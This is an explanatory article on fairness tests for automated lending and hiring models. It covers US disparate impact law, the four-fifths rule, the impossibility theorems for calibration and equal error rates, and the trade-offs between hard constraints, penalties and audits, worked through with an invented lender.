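# Fairness as a Hard Constraint in Automated Lending and Hiring Decisions

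## How automated lending and hiring decisions are made and judged for discrimination

Banks and employers use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan or a job interview. These models estimate how likely an applicant is to repay the loan or do well in the job, based on the applicant's recorded information and the histories of earlier borrowers or employees. The company then acts on the estimate, sometimes without anyone reviewing the case.

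Groups can fare very differently under an automated lending or hiring system even when nobody intends it and the data contain no column for race or sex. Computer scientists have proposed several statistical tests of whether a system treats groups fairly, and US employment law has had its own test since the 1970s. When groups differ in how often they repay loans or succeed in jobs, no useful but imperfect model can pass all the common tests at once, though each sounds reasonable on its own. Companies and regulators therefore have to decide which tests to enforce, if any, and when. Some people want a fairness limit built into the model before it decides any cases, while others would let the model predict as well as it can and check the outcomes afterwards.

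### From application to decision

Suppose someone applies for a loan online. She types in her income, rent and employer, the lender adds her credit history, and software turns all of it into a row of numbers. The lender has already fitted a model to several years of old loans, for which it knows who repaid. The model converts her row into a score of 90%, meaning about nine in ten borrowers with records like hers repaid.

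To turn a score into a decision, the lender needs a threshold, which it usually bases on expected profit. Suppose the lender earns $700 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $1,300 on a default. If an applicant's chance of repaying is *s*, the lender's average profit on the loan is 700*s* − 1,300(1 − *s*) dollars, which is positive when *s* is above 0.65. So the lender approves everyone who scores more than 65%. It approves our applicant, on whose loan it expects to make $500, and refuses an applicant with a score of 40%, on whose loan it would lose $500 on average.

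A job application goes through much the same steps. Suppose 400 people apply to a call centre. Software extracts each person's experience, qualifications and answers to a short test, and a model that the employer has fitted to the performance ratings of past staff uses them to produce a score. The recruiter interviews the 40 applicants with the highest scores, so the threshold depends on who else applies rather than being a fixed number. The outcome the model predicts is also less objective than loan repayment, because a performance rating is a manager's opinion. If managers have marked down one group unfairly, a model that predicts their ratings well will reproduce the unfairness.

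A person often makes the final decision, especially in hiring. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, mostly assumes that the algorithm decides alone, but argues that the core problems remain when it only supports or informs a human. That seems right for the arithmetic below, which depends on who gets a loan or a job, not on who made the decision. He also notes that the data are limited because a company often learns the outcome only for the people it accepted. The lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and the employer never sees the work of someone it did not hire.

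### The table of outcomes

One applicant cannot show whether a system is fair to groups. Imagine, then, that the lender has 2,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B, and that its model is so crude that it produces only two scores, 90% and 40%. In group A, 800 people have the high score. In group B, 400 do. The scores are honest in both groups: 90% of the high scorers would repay a loan, and 40% of the low scorers would. The lender approves the high scorers and refuses the rest. (The figures are invented, and the gap between the groups is wide so that its effects are easy to see.)

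| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A: approved** | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| **Group A: refused** | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| **Group B: approved** | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| **Group B: refused** | 240 | 360 | 600 |

A real lender would have to estimate the values in the rows for refused applicants, for the reason Kilbertus gives, but we can know them here because the lender is invented.

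Each group has its own two-by-two table here, and all the usual measures are ratios of the counts in that table. The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the outcome the model is meant to predict. In group A, 80% would repay (800 of 1,000), and in group B, 60% would (600 of 1,000). The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants that the system approves, 80% in group A and 40% in group B.

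Each error rate is calculated from only one column. The *true positive rate* is the share of people who would repay that the lender approves. It is 90% in group A (720 of 800) and 60% in group B (360 of 600). The *false positive rate* is the share of people who would default that the lender approves, which is 40% in group A and 10% in group B. "Positive" means approval, so a false positive costs the lender money, while a false negative denies a loan to a creditworthy person. The lender refuses one in ten creditworthy people in group A and four in ten in group B.

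The rows, by contrast, show that 90% of the people the lender approved repay in each group (720 of 800 in group A and 360 of 400 in group B).

### The criteria

Each common fairness criterion requires one of these quantities to be the same across groups. Here, *Y* = 1 if the applicant would repay, *D* = 1 if the lender approves, *S* is the score, and *G* is the group.

| Criterion | Condition | The invented lender |
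|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | P(*D*=1 \| *G*=A) = P(*D*=1 \| *G*=B) | Fails: 80% and 40% |
| Equal error rates | P(*D*=1 \| *Y*=*y*, *G*=A) = P(*D*=1 \| *Y*=*y*, *G*=B), for *y* = 1 and *y* = 0 | Fails: 90% and 60%; 40% and 10% |
| Calibration | P(*Y*=1 \| *S*=*s*, *G*=*g*) = *s*, for every score and group | Passes |
| Predictive parity | P(*Y*=1 \| *D*=1, *G*=A) = P(*Y*=1 \| *D*=1, *G*=B) | Passes: 90% and 90% |

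Under *equal selection rates* (also called demographic parity or independence), the lender must approve the same share of each group, regardless of who would repay. Under *equal error rates* (equalized odds, or separation), the chance of approval must not depend on group among people who would repay, nor among people who would default. Equal opportunity is a weaker version that applies this requirement only to people who would repay.

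*Calibration* requires scores to match actual rates in every group, so that 70% of people with a score of 70% have the outcome. *Predictive parity* applies to decisions and requires that approved applicants succeed at the same rate in each group. The two coincide in this example because only one score lies above the threshold. A model that produces more distinct scores above the threshold can satisfy calibration without satisfying predictive parity. If most approved applicants in one group scored 95% and most in the other scored 70%, the approved borrowers would repay at different rates even if the scores were calibrated.

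The lender and a rejected applicant can both read the lender's results correctly and still disagree about whether its decisions were fair. The lender can point out that it used one threshold for everybody and that a score of 90% means the same thing whoever has it. A woman in group B who would have repaid, but was among the 240 refused, can answer that equally reliable people in group A had a much better chance of getting a loan.

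### What US law prohibits

*Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. An example is a lender that requires a score of 65% from applicants of one race and 75% from applicants of another. *Disparate impact* is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whether or not the harm was intended. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, covers both, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about promotions in a fire department.

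The second kind goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power ran a generating station in Draper, North Carolina, with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Until 1965 it employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job anywhere else in the plant. When the company ended that policy, it began requiring a high school diploma to transfer out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new employees seeking jobs outside Labor. The passing scores were near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

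Duke Power applied the same diploma and test requirements to everyone, and the lower courts found no intent to discriminate. But in North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used had passed 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates. The company had never studied whether the diploma or the tests were related to the work, and white employees who had met neither requirement were doing their jobs well and being promoted. The Court ruled against Duke Power, holding that good intent does not excuse a requirement that excludes Black workers and has no demonstrable link to job performance. It wrote that "the touchstone is business necessity", and also said that Congress did not want employers to prefer less qualified applicants because of their race.

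Software that compares an applicant's score with a threshold works like a test with a pass mark, so the same reasoning applies to it with little change. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, addressed this in *Title VII and AI* (2023), a document on how existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use artificial intelligence.

Congress wrote the burden of proof into the statute in 1991. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 2000e–2*, a case has three steps:

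1. The person who complains must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. If nobody can separate the parts of a decision process for analysis, the whole process may count as one practice, an exception that could matter for a model that blends hundreds of inputs.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
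3. Even if the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. Lawyers call it a *less discriminatory alternative*: it serves the same business purpose with a smaller disparity.

The statute doesn't say how large a disparity must be to count at the first step. Federal guidelines from 1978 supply a rule of thumb, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1607.4* (2024). A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the *four-fifths rule*, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The invented lender's ratio is 40% divided by 80%, or 0.5, but the guidelines cover employers, so for a lender the figure is only a point of comparison. The ratio for Duke Power's diploma rule is about 0.35, based on the census figures.

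The guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio of the hiring rates is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8, and the guidelines allow for differences based on such small numbers. If a large company hires 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, well above the 0.8 threshold, but chance would almost never produce that gap. Under the guidelines, smaller differences may still amount to adverse impact when they are both statistically and practically significant.

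The four-fifths rule compares groups' selection rates and allows some slack, but this comparison is only the first step in judging whether a hiring practice discriminates. A low ratio opens an inquiry, and the employer can still justify the practice by showing that it relates to the job. That showing depends more on whether the score predicts anything than on how many people from each group pass. The statute also states that nothing in it requires preferential treatment to correct a numerical imbalance. Equal error rates are not part of any of the three steps.

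Lending has its own statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and its rules are known as Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recently cut those rules, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the resulting lawsuit. Federal agencies turned against disparate impact in 2025 and 2026. The Federal Trade Commission joined others in ending enforcement, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), though only Congress can repeal the statute.

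### Constraint, penalty and audit

If the lender, or someone with power over it, decides that a ratio of 0.5 is unacceptable, they can act on that decision in more than one way.

A *hard constraint* is a condition the decision rule must meet even if this reduces accuracy or profit. The lender chooses the most profitable rule that satisfies it. In practice, a constraint comes with a *tolerance*, the largest gap between groups that it allows, because real data rarely permit an exact match. With the four-fifths figure as the tolerance, the lender would have to raise group B's selection rate to 64% if group A's stayed at 80%. It would need to make 240 more loans, all to people with a score of 40%, at an expected loss of $500 each. This would reduce its expected profit of $600,000 by $120,000. A low scorer in group B may also get a loan when a low scorer in group A does not, which raises the issue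 of disparate treatment again.

With a *penalty*, the lender instead maximizes profit minus λ (lambda) times the difference in selection rates, and somebody has to choose λ. The penalty is only part of the calculation, and nobody actually pays it. Suppose each extra approval in group B narrows the gap by a tenth of a percentage point. If λ is $4,000 per point, the extra approval saves $400 in penalty but loses $500 in profit, so the lender changes nothing and the ratio stays at 0.5. If λ is $6,000 per point, the approval saves $600, so the lender closes the gap completely. It could do that by approving low scorers in group B or by refusing high scorers in group A, since each such decision loses $500 in profit. A model with many different scores would respond more gradually, but a penalty, unlike a constraint, would still let the gap remain if closing it lost too much profit.

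In an *ex post audit*, someone counts outcomes by group after the company has built or deployed the system, and compares the gap with a tolerance. The model's objective stays the same. For the lender, the audit would give a figure of 0.5, which would change nothing by itself. A regulator might then demand a justification, a plaintiff might sue, or the lender's own staff might look for another model. The three steps of a Title VII case also begin with the disparity and then turn to the reasons for it.

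All of these methods require knowing or guessing each applicant's group, even if the model never uses it to score anyone. The 1978 guidelines therefore call for employers to keep records of their selection results by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer has kept no such records and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer an adverse impact from their absence.

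## What the impossibility theorems prove, and how much room small tolerances leave

In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program some US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated Black defendants low-risk about half as often as white defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of Black and white defendants rated high-risk went on to reoffend. Other researchers checked the scores and found them calibrated.

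Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalyzed the records of 6,150 Black and white defendants whom COMPAS scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Both sides' figures were correct. The gap in error rates remained with the cutoff for "high risk" at 7 out of 10, rather than ProPublica's cutoff of above 4, which some critics had called too low. The two findings are compatible because 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in the data reoffended. When base rates differ, a rating that is equally reliable in both groups must have different error rates for each.

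Researchers who studied educational and employment tests had already met this problem. Darlington and Thorndike published on it in 1971, the year of the *Griggs* decision, followed by Cole in 1973 and Petersen and Novick in 1976. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how their field proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they cannot all hold at once. Calibration remained an accepted standard (a calibrated test is "free from predictive bias"), but the conflicts between definitions received little attention for the most part until COMPAS renewed interest in them.

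### The arithmetic behind the dispute

Chouldechova's result comes from counting the same people in two ways. Take a group of *N* loan applicants with base rate *p*. The lender approves TPR × *p* × *N* people who would repay, where TPR is the true positive rate. Let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of approved applicants who repay, which is the quantity that predictive parity equalizes. Then for each approved applicant who repays, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV approved applicants who default. Multiplying the two gives the number of bad loans. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who would default gives the false positive rate:

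FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR, their false positive rates can differ only because of *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of repaying. So if their base rates differ, their false positive rates must differ too, unless PPV is 100% or the lender approves no one who would repay.

Suppose the invented lender fits a new model in a new city. It again has 1,000 applicants from each group, but now 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. In both groups, it approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants, and 80% of the people it approves repay. In group A, it approves 600 loans, of which 480 are good and 120 are bad. Since 400 people in group A would default, the false positive rate is 30%. In group B, it approves 400 loans, of which 320 are good and 80 are bad. Since 600 people in group B would default, the false positive rate is 13.3%. The odds of repaying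 and the false positive rate are both 2.25 times as high in A as in B. The impact ratio is B's approval rate of 40% divided by A's 60%, or 0.67.

A higher false positive rate can help or hurt a group, depending on the setting. At the lender, unreliable applicants in group A are more likely to get a loan than those in group B. For COMPAS, a false positive was a high-risk rating for someone who did not reoffend, so the same arithmetic hurt the group with the higher base rate. With the Broward County base rates, equal PPV and equal TPR alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also gave high-risk ratings to a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did, which raises the ratio further.

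If group B must have the same error rates as group A, the lender still approves 320 of B's creditworthy applicants, but it must also approve 30% of the people who would default, which is 180 people instead of 80. Group B then has 500 approvals, and only 64% of them repay, compared with 80% in group A. All 100 extra loans go to people who will default, which is costly for the lender and probably for the borrowers. The impact ratio rises to 0.83, enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

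A difference in base rates alone can make a model's predictions less reliable for one group than for another, even if the model recognizes each outcome equally well in both. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) shows this with invented parole figures. Half of 1,000 women succeed on parole, and the model misclassifies 40% of those who succeed and 40% of those who fail. Its predictions of success and of failure are each wrong 40% of the time. For men, the paper doubles the number who fail and keeps both error rates at 40%. Predictions of failure are now wrong only 25% of the time, but predictions of success are wrong 57% of the time. When the model is retuned so that its predictions of success are as reliable for men as for women, it wrongly predicts success for 20% of the men who fail, compared with 40% of the women who fail.

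### The theorem for scores

A lender might hope to escape by working with scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not help. They ask for three conditions:

- Calibration within each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
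- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions are versions of equal error rates for scores. Under the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. This holds for any method of assigning scores, including human judgment and randomized methods. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the scorer knows the true outcome rate for every kind of record, so a real lender, who has to estimate those rates, is in a worse position.

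The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome: 100 people with a score of 70% contribute 70 to the total, and 70 of them repay. Let *x* be the average score of people who would default and *y* the average score of people who would repay. Then for a group with base rate *p*,

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

Balance means that *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. For the invented lender, they must therefore satisfy both 0.4*x* + 0.6*y* = 0.6 and 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* = 0.4. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so everyone who would default scores 0% and everyone who would repay scores 100%. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same, and many pairs of values would satisfy them.

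Suppose the lender scores each applicant by the repayment rate among applicants in the same group who received the same decision. Approved applicants score 80% in both groups. Refused applicants score 30% in group A, where 120 of 400 would repay, and 13.3% in group B, where 80 of 600 would. These scores are calibrated by construction, but their averages differ between the groups. Applicants who would repay average 70% in group A and 67% in group B, and those who would default average 45% in group A and 22% in group B.

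Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found in *On Fairness and Calibration* that a lender can sometimes keep calibration and close one of those two gaps, but that the best way to do so is unattractive. If the lender cannot improve its predictions for the group that fares worse on the chosen measure, it has to make its predictions for the other group less accurate. It picks some members of this second group at random, ignores what it knows about them, and gives them the group's base rate as their score.

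To close the three-point gap among creditworthy applicants, the invented lender would have to withhold the scores of a random third of group A and give those people 60% instead. Since its approval threshold is 65%, it would refuse all of them, including 160 creditworthy applicants it would otherwise have approved. The lender cannot close the gap among applicants who would default, because even withholding every score in group B would raise the average among its defaulters only to 40%, below group A's 45%. Pleiss and colleagues concluded that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to look for a relaxed version of both.

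### Adding equal selection rates

Equal selection rates also conflict with the other criteria, in different ways that Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) worked out pair by pair in *Fairness Metrics*. If the error rates are equal across groups, the difference in selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). For the invented lender with equal error rates, that is 20 points times 0.5, or 10 points, which matches its selection rates of 60% and 50%. To make the selection rates equal too, TPR would have to equal FPR, and the lender's decisions would be no better than chance at separating creditworthy applicants from those who will default.

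Equal selection rates and predictive parity can both hold, but only if the true positive rates are inversely proportional to the base rates. The lender could approve 400 people in each group, with 320 in each repaying, but it would then approve 80% of the creditworthy applicants in group B and only 53% of those in group A.

| The invented lender in the new city | Approvals, A and B | TPR | FPR | Approved who repay | Impact ratio |
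|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal TPR and predictive parity | 600 and 400 | 80%, 80% | 30%, 13.3% | 80%, 80% | 0.67 |
| Equal error rates | 600 and 500 | 80%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 80%, 64% | 0.83 |
| Equal selection rates and predictive parity | 400 and 400 | 53%, 80% | 20%, 13.3% | 80%, 80% | 1.00 |

Calibrated scores average out to the base rate in each group, so their averages must differ when the base rates differ. A single cutoff can still happen to approve both groups at the same rate. In an example from Garg and colleagues, two groups of 100 applicants each have 60 people with scores of 50% or 75%, in different proportions. A cutoff of 49% approves 60 people from each group, although the groups' base rates are 56% and 51%. Raising the cutoff to 55% approves 40 people from one group and 20 from the other, so whether a lender passes an equal-selection test here depends on where it sets the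 cutoff.

### How much a tolerance helps

All of this concerns exact equality. Do the theorems still bind with a tolerance of a few points?

The theorems restrict scores quite tightly even when small tolerances are allowed. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: if a score nearly meets their three conditions, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Suppose the invented lender's scores stay calibrated, but the average score of creditworthy applicants can differ by up to five points between the groups, and so can the average score of people who would default. By the two equations above, creditworthy applicants must then average at least 90% in group A and at least 85% in group B. The lender's actual averages are 70% and 67%, so it would need a far better model to meet even a five-point tolerance.

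*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) expresses the theorem's trade-off as an equation. It assumes that the score is calibrated over the whole population, though not necessarily within each group. The equation adds up the gaps between groups in calibration and in average score, with the score gaps measured separately for people who have the outcome and people who do not. It weights each gap by how many people it concerns and how well both groups are represented among them. The weighted sum always equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the groups are spread between the two outcomes.

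The invented lender's scores have a mean squared error of 0.157. Group A supplies 60% of the people who would repay and 40% of the people who would default, a difference of 0.2. The budget is therefore 0.157 × 0.2, or about 0.031. Calibration uses none of it, so the gaps in average score use it all. Each has a weight of 0.12:

0.12 × 0.033 + 0.12 × 0.228 ≈ 0.031

An adjustment that doesn't change the model's accuracy can only redistribute the unfairness, while one that makes the model less accurate increases the total. For example, if the lender withholds a third of group A's scores, as in the method of Pleiss and colleagues, the gap among creditworthy applicants disappears, but the gap among people who would default widens from 23 points to 28. Better predictions reduce the total, so Elzayn and Goldin regard accuracy and fairness as complements. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel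 in the sum, so a small total could hide two large gaps that favor different groups.

Small tolerances leave more room for fair decisions than for fair scores. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) asked how often a classifier could have nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV for two groups. They used a solver to enumerate the possible combinations of rates in steps of one percentage point, over many pairs of base rates. With no tolerance, it found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. With a tolerance of ten points, it found 199,314. At five points, there were still many when the base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially if both were near 50%. For equal accuracy instead of equal PPV as the third criterion, they give a formula for the share of all error-rate combinations that qualify. With a five-point tolerance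 and a 20-point difference in base rates, that share is three-quarters.

They then tested five real datasets, including school exams in Ukraine, loans in Taiwan and US census surveys. For each of 32 combinations of outcome and group, they looked for a way to select people that met all three criteria within a small tolerance, with the share of wrong selections fixed at 30%. They found one for at least some selection sizes in all but three cases. One of the three was a German-language exam with outcome rates of 27% among rural students and 9% among urban ones. The criteria were much easier to meet for long commutes, even though the rates for racial groups differed by about 21 points, because those rates were closer to 50%.

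This shows that suitable selections exist, but not that anyone can find them in practice. The search used the true outcomes, which a lender does not have when someone applies. Bell and colleagues note that a function could reproduce any such selection by looking up each person's position in the dataset. They leave open how to train a model to make such a selection from the applicants' features.

Suppose the invented lender had a better model that approved 544 people in group A, 480 of whom repay, and 402 in group B, 336 of whom repay. The true positive rates would be 80% and 84%, the false positive rates 16% and 11%, and the PPVs 88% and 84%, so every gap would be within five points. Compared with its actual model, the lender would have to cut the bad loans in group A from 120 to 64 without losing any good ones. The tolerance makes it possible to satisfy all three measures, but only with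 a more accurate model or much stricter approvals.

Even then, two gaps would remain that Bell and colleagues' three criteria don't cover. About 26% of the refused applicants in group A would have repaid, compared with 11% in group B. A calibrated score has to reflect that difference, which is why tolerances help much less with scores than with decisions. Selection rates would also differ, with an impact ratio of 0.74, so the improved lender would fall short of four-fifths despite passing three near-equality tests. Matsui Smola and Smola give a limit for combining equal selection rates with equal error rates. In each group, TPR minus FPR can be no larger than the sum of the selection-rate gap and the larger error-rate gap, divided by the difference in base rates. With gaps of five points each and base rates 20 points apart, TPR minus FPR can be at most 50 points. The lender's actual model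 has 50 points in group A and 67 in group B.

### Testing scores and decisions separately

In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) avoid the conflict without any tolerance. The theorems apply both criteria to the same thing, either a score or a decision. Reich and Vijaykumar instead require the score to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates when a lender applies one cutoff to everybody. Because the scores are calibrated, the lender has no reason to use different cutoffs for different groups.

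They showed that, for any given cutoff, this is possible exactly when approved applicants in each group repay at or above the cutoff rate and refused applicants repay below it. Each group's approved applicants can then be scored at their overall repayment rate, and its refused applicants at theirs, and the cutoff will separate the two. When the invented lender forces equal error rates, group B's approved applicants repay at 64%, one point below its cutoff, so a lender that relied on a calibrated score would refuse them all.

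If more informative data let the lender bring the false positive rate to 28% in both groups and keep the true positive rate at 80%, approved applicants would score 81% in group A and 66% in group B. Refused applicants would score 29% and 16%. These scores would be calibrated, and a cutoff of 65% would give equal error rates. Consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, average scores for creditworthy applicants would still differ, at 71% in group A and 56% in group B. Predictive parity would also fail, by 15 percentage points.

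This solution is odd because the lender's existing model could pick out 400 people in group B of whom 80% would repay, and the new score gives them the same score as 88 more people who would default. Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that equal error rates require departing from the most accurate decisions, even when scores are calibrated. On the COMPAS data, their method removed the differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. In a lending application, it raised both the lender's profit and creditworthy applicants' chances of a loan compared with a model that left out sensitive features, so a lender that already used everything it knew would have less to gain.

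The theorems treat base rates as fixed, but people may behave differently if they know how an algorithm will judge them. A more recent reply, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026), models people who choose whether to comply with a rule depending on what is at stake, such as the size of a fine or a benefit. Its method first adds randomness to the decisions until the groups' error rates match, then adjusts the stakes separately for each group until both comply at the same rate. With equal base rates and equal error rates, predictive parity follows from the identity.

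The drawback is that the same decision has different consequences for members of different groups. A lender might have to charge group B a different late fee, for example, which looks a lot like disparate treatment. Penn and Patty acknowledge this and show that equal stakes are compatible with everything else in some circumstances, but not in general. The model also seems better suited to tax compliance than to loans, because a borrower who loses her job may default whatever the fee.

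### Why a longer checklist does not certify fairness

A lender might pass several tests at once, by tolerance or by design, but Matsui Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of tests would certify it as fair. The earlier theorems show that certain criteria cannot hold together. In this one, every criterion on the list holds exactly and another still fails, even when base rates are equal.

Many criteria compare the average of some quantity in the two groups. For equal selection rates, the quantity is 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a refused one. Matsui Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and it is met if that distance is zero. A finite list of criteria covers only finitely many directions. If the groups' data differ but meet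 every criterion on the list, the arrow must point in a direction the list doesn't cover, and a criterion that measures along the arrow will fail.

Two groups of applicants could have the same average income and the same spread of incomes, but one could still contain more very poor people. The groups would then fail a test that compared the number of very poor people in each. Even if they matched on that too, they could differ in some other way.

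The theorem sets a demanding standard for certification, that the two groups' data have the same distribution. Someone who thinks fairness means only calibration does not need to worry about it. The criterion that fails can be any function of the recorded features, including one with no bearing on who gets a loan, so it may not interest anyone. Matsui Smola and Smola limit their results to two groups and a yes-or-no outcome. They also point out that a restricted family of criteria can be certified. For example, ten tests are enough for all weighted sums of ten features.

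Matsui Smola and Smola also show that the largest difference a list of fairness criteria can miss shrinks as the list grows, if the criteria are well chosen. In their experiments on the COMPAS data, the difference left after the two best criteria was too small to measure. Those criteria were mathematically optimal, though, and the usual ones may not do as well. They advise choosing criteria deliberately for the people a model affects, and suggest that equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice and equal selection rates in hiring.

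## The case for building fairness limits into the model

A company whose model cannot pass every fairness test can still make it pass one. Some researchers argue that the company should choose a test and make it a hard constraint before the model decides any cases.

A limit set in advance can prevent a harm that a court could only compensate. Duke Power's aptitude tests took effect in July 1965, and the Supreme Court did not rule against them until 1971. A court cannot give someone who missed out on a better job in 1966 the career that might have followed. Many people never get to court. A rejected applicant seldom knows how other applicants fared, and if she sues, she may have to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard this can be when an employer uses a large AI system.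 The plaintiff needs computing power and training data that few people have, and the employer may withhold its own data and model as trade secrets. A limit built into training puts the work on the company, which already has the data, the model and the engineers.

A built-in limit also requires someone to state the value choice. A lender that only maximizes profit still chooses how its mistakes fall on different groups, but nobody has to write that choice down. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a stated limit is a claim about the model that people can check and contest, and that relaxing it is a visible change. With a penalty, a developer can loosen the fairness requirement by lowering λ and calling it tuning. Profit can also outweigh a penalty, as it did for the invented lender at $4,000 per percentage point, but not a hard constraint.

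Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a fairness constraint can give lenders a reason to improve their predictions. A lender that predicts poorly for a small group will often refuse its members, and has little reason to spend money on learning which of them would repay. If the lender must approve the same share of creditworthy people in every group, its poor predictions cost it money instead. It can reduce that cost by collecting better data, which applicants cannot do for themselves.

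These arguments assume that the limit really is a requirement. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty works better than a constraint for a preference or a quantity with no clear threshold.

### Writing the limit down

In symbols, the designer looks for the decision rule *h* that solves

minimize loss(*h*) subject to |*m*<sub>A</sub>(*h*) − *m*<sub>B</sub>(*h*)| ≤ ε

The loss can be the error rate or the profit the lender forgoes, and ε is the tolerance. The quantity *m* is the rate that the criterion compares, such as the selection rate. Equalizing error rates requires two such limits, one for each rate.

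People who favor built-in limits can use the impossibility theorems to identify which criteria a designer must choose between, such as equal error rates and predictive parity.

Some criteria are also easier to impose than others. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) handles any limit on an average over a fixed set of people, such as everyone in group B or everyone in group B who would repay. Predictive parity does not fit this form because it concerns approved applicants, a set that changes with the decision rule. Calibration does not fit for a similar reason. Pleiss and colleagues point out that a normally well-calibrated model can lose its calibration when other constraints are added to its training.

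### Different thresholds for each group

Hardt and colleagues change only how the lender turns the trained model's scores into decisions. For each group, they plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The resulting ROC curve shows how well the score separates people who would repay from people who would default. The lender can also reach points below the curve by choosing at random between two thresholds.

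Equal error rates require both groups to be at the same point, so the lender picks the most profitable point in the region under both curves.

In the lender's first city, approving all the high scorers gives group A a false positive rate of 40% and a true positive rate of 90%. Group B's rates are 10% and 60%. The best pair of rates that both groups can reach is about 31% and 69%. To reach those rates, the lender approves all 400 high scorers in group B and 3 in 13 of the low scorers, chosen at random. In group A, it approves 10 in 13 of the high scorers, also chosen at random, and refuses everyone else. The lender's expected profit falls from $600,000 to about $438,000.

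Two people in group A with the same score of 90% can now get different answers by lottery. The odds also depend on group, so people in one group can't get the odds that people in the other group get. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) discusses this problem. Equal opportunity avoids the lottery when scores vary smoothly, because the lender has to match only one rate and can do so with one fixed threshold per group.

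Hardt and colleagues tested these rules on 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, and compared its profit under each rule with the most it could earn by setting a separate threshold for each racial group.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equal error rates | 80.2% |
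| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Equal error rates cost the lender so much because it must classify every group as poorly as the group whose defaults it predicts least accurately. The exact percentages depend on this lender's costs and on a broad definition of default, which counted a payment 90 days overdue on any account.

Hardt and colleagues are more cautious about their criterion than some of its users. They describe two situations that produce identical data on scores, groups and outcomes. In one, the score uses a feature such as the language an applicant speaks at home, which reveals her group but has no other bearing on repayment. In the other, it uses income, which bears on repayment directly. An equal-error limit removes profiling in the first situation and adds a group-based correction in the second, but the lender cannot tell from these data which situation it is in. They therefore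 treat a violation as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

### A game over the price of violations

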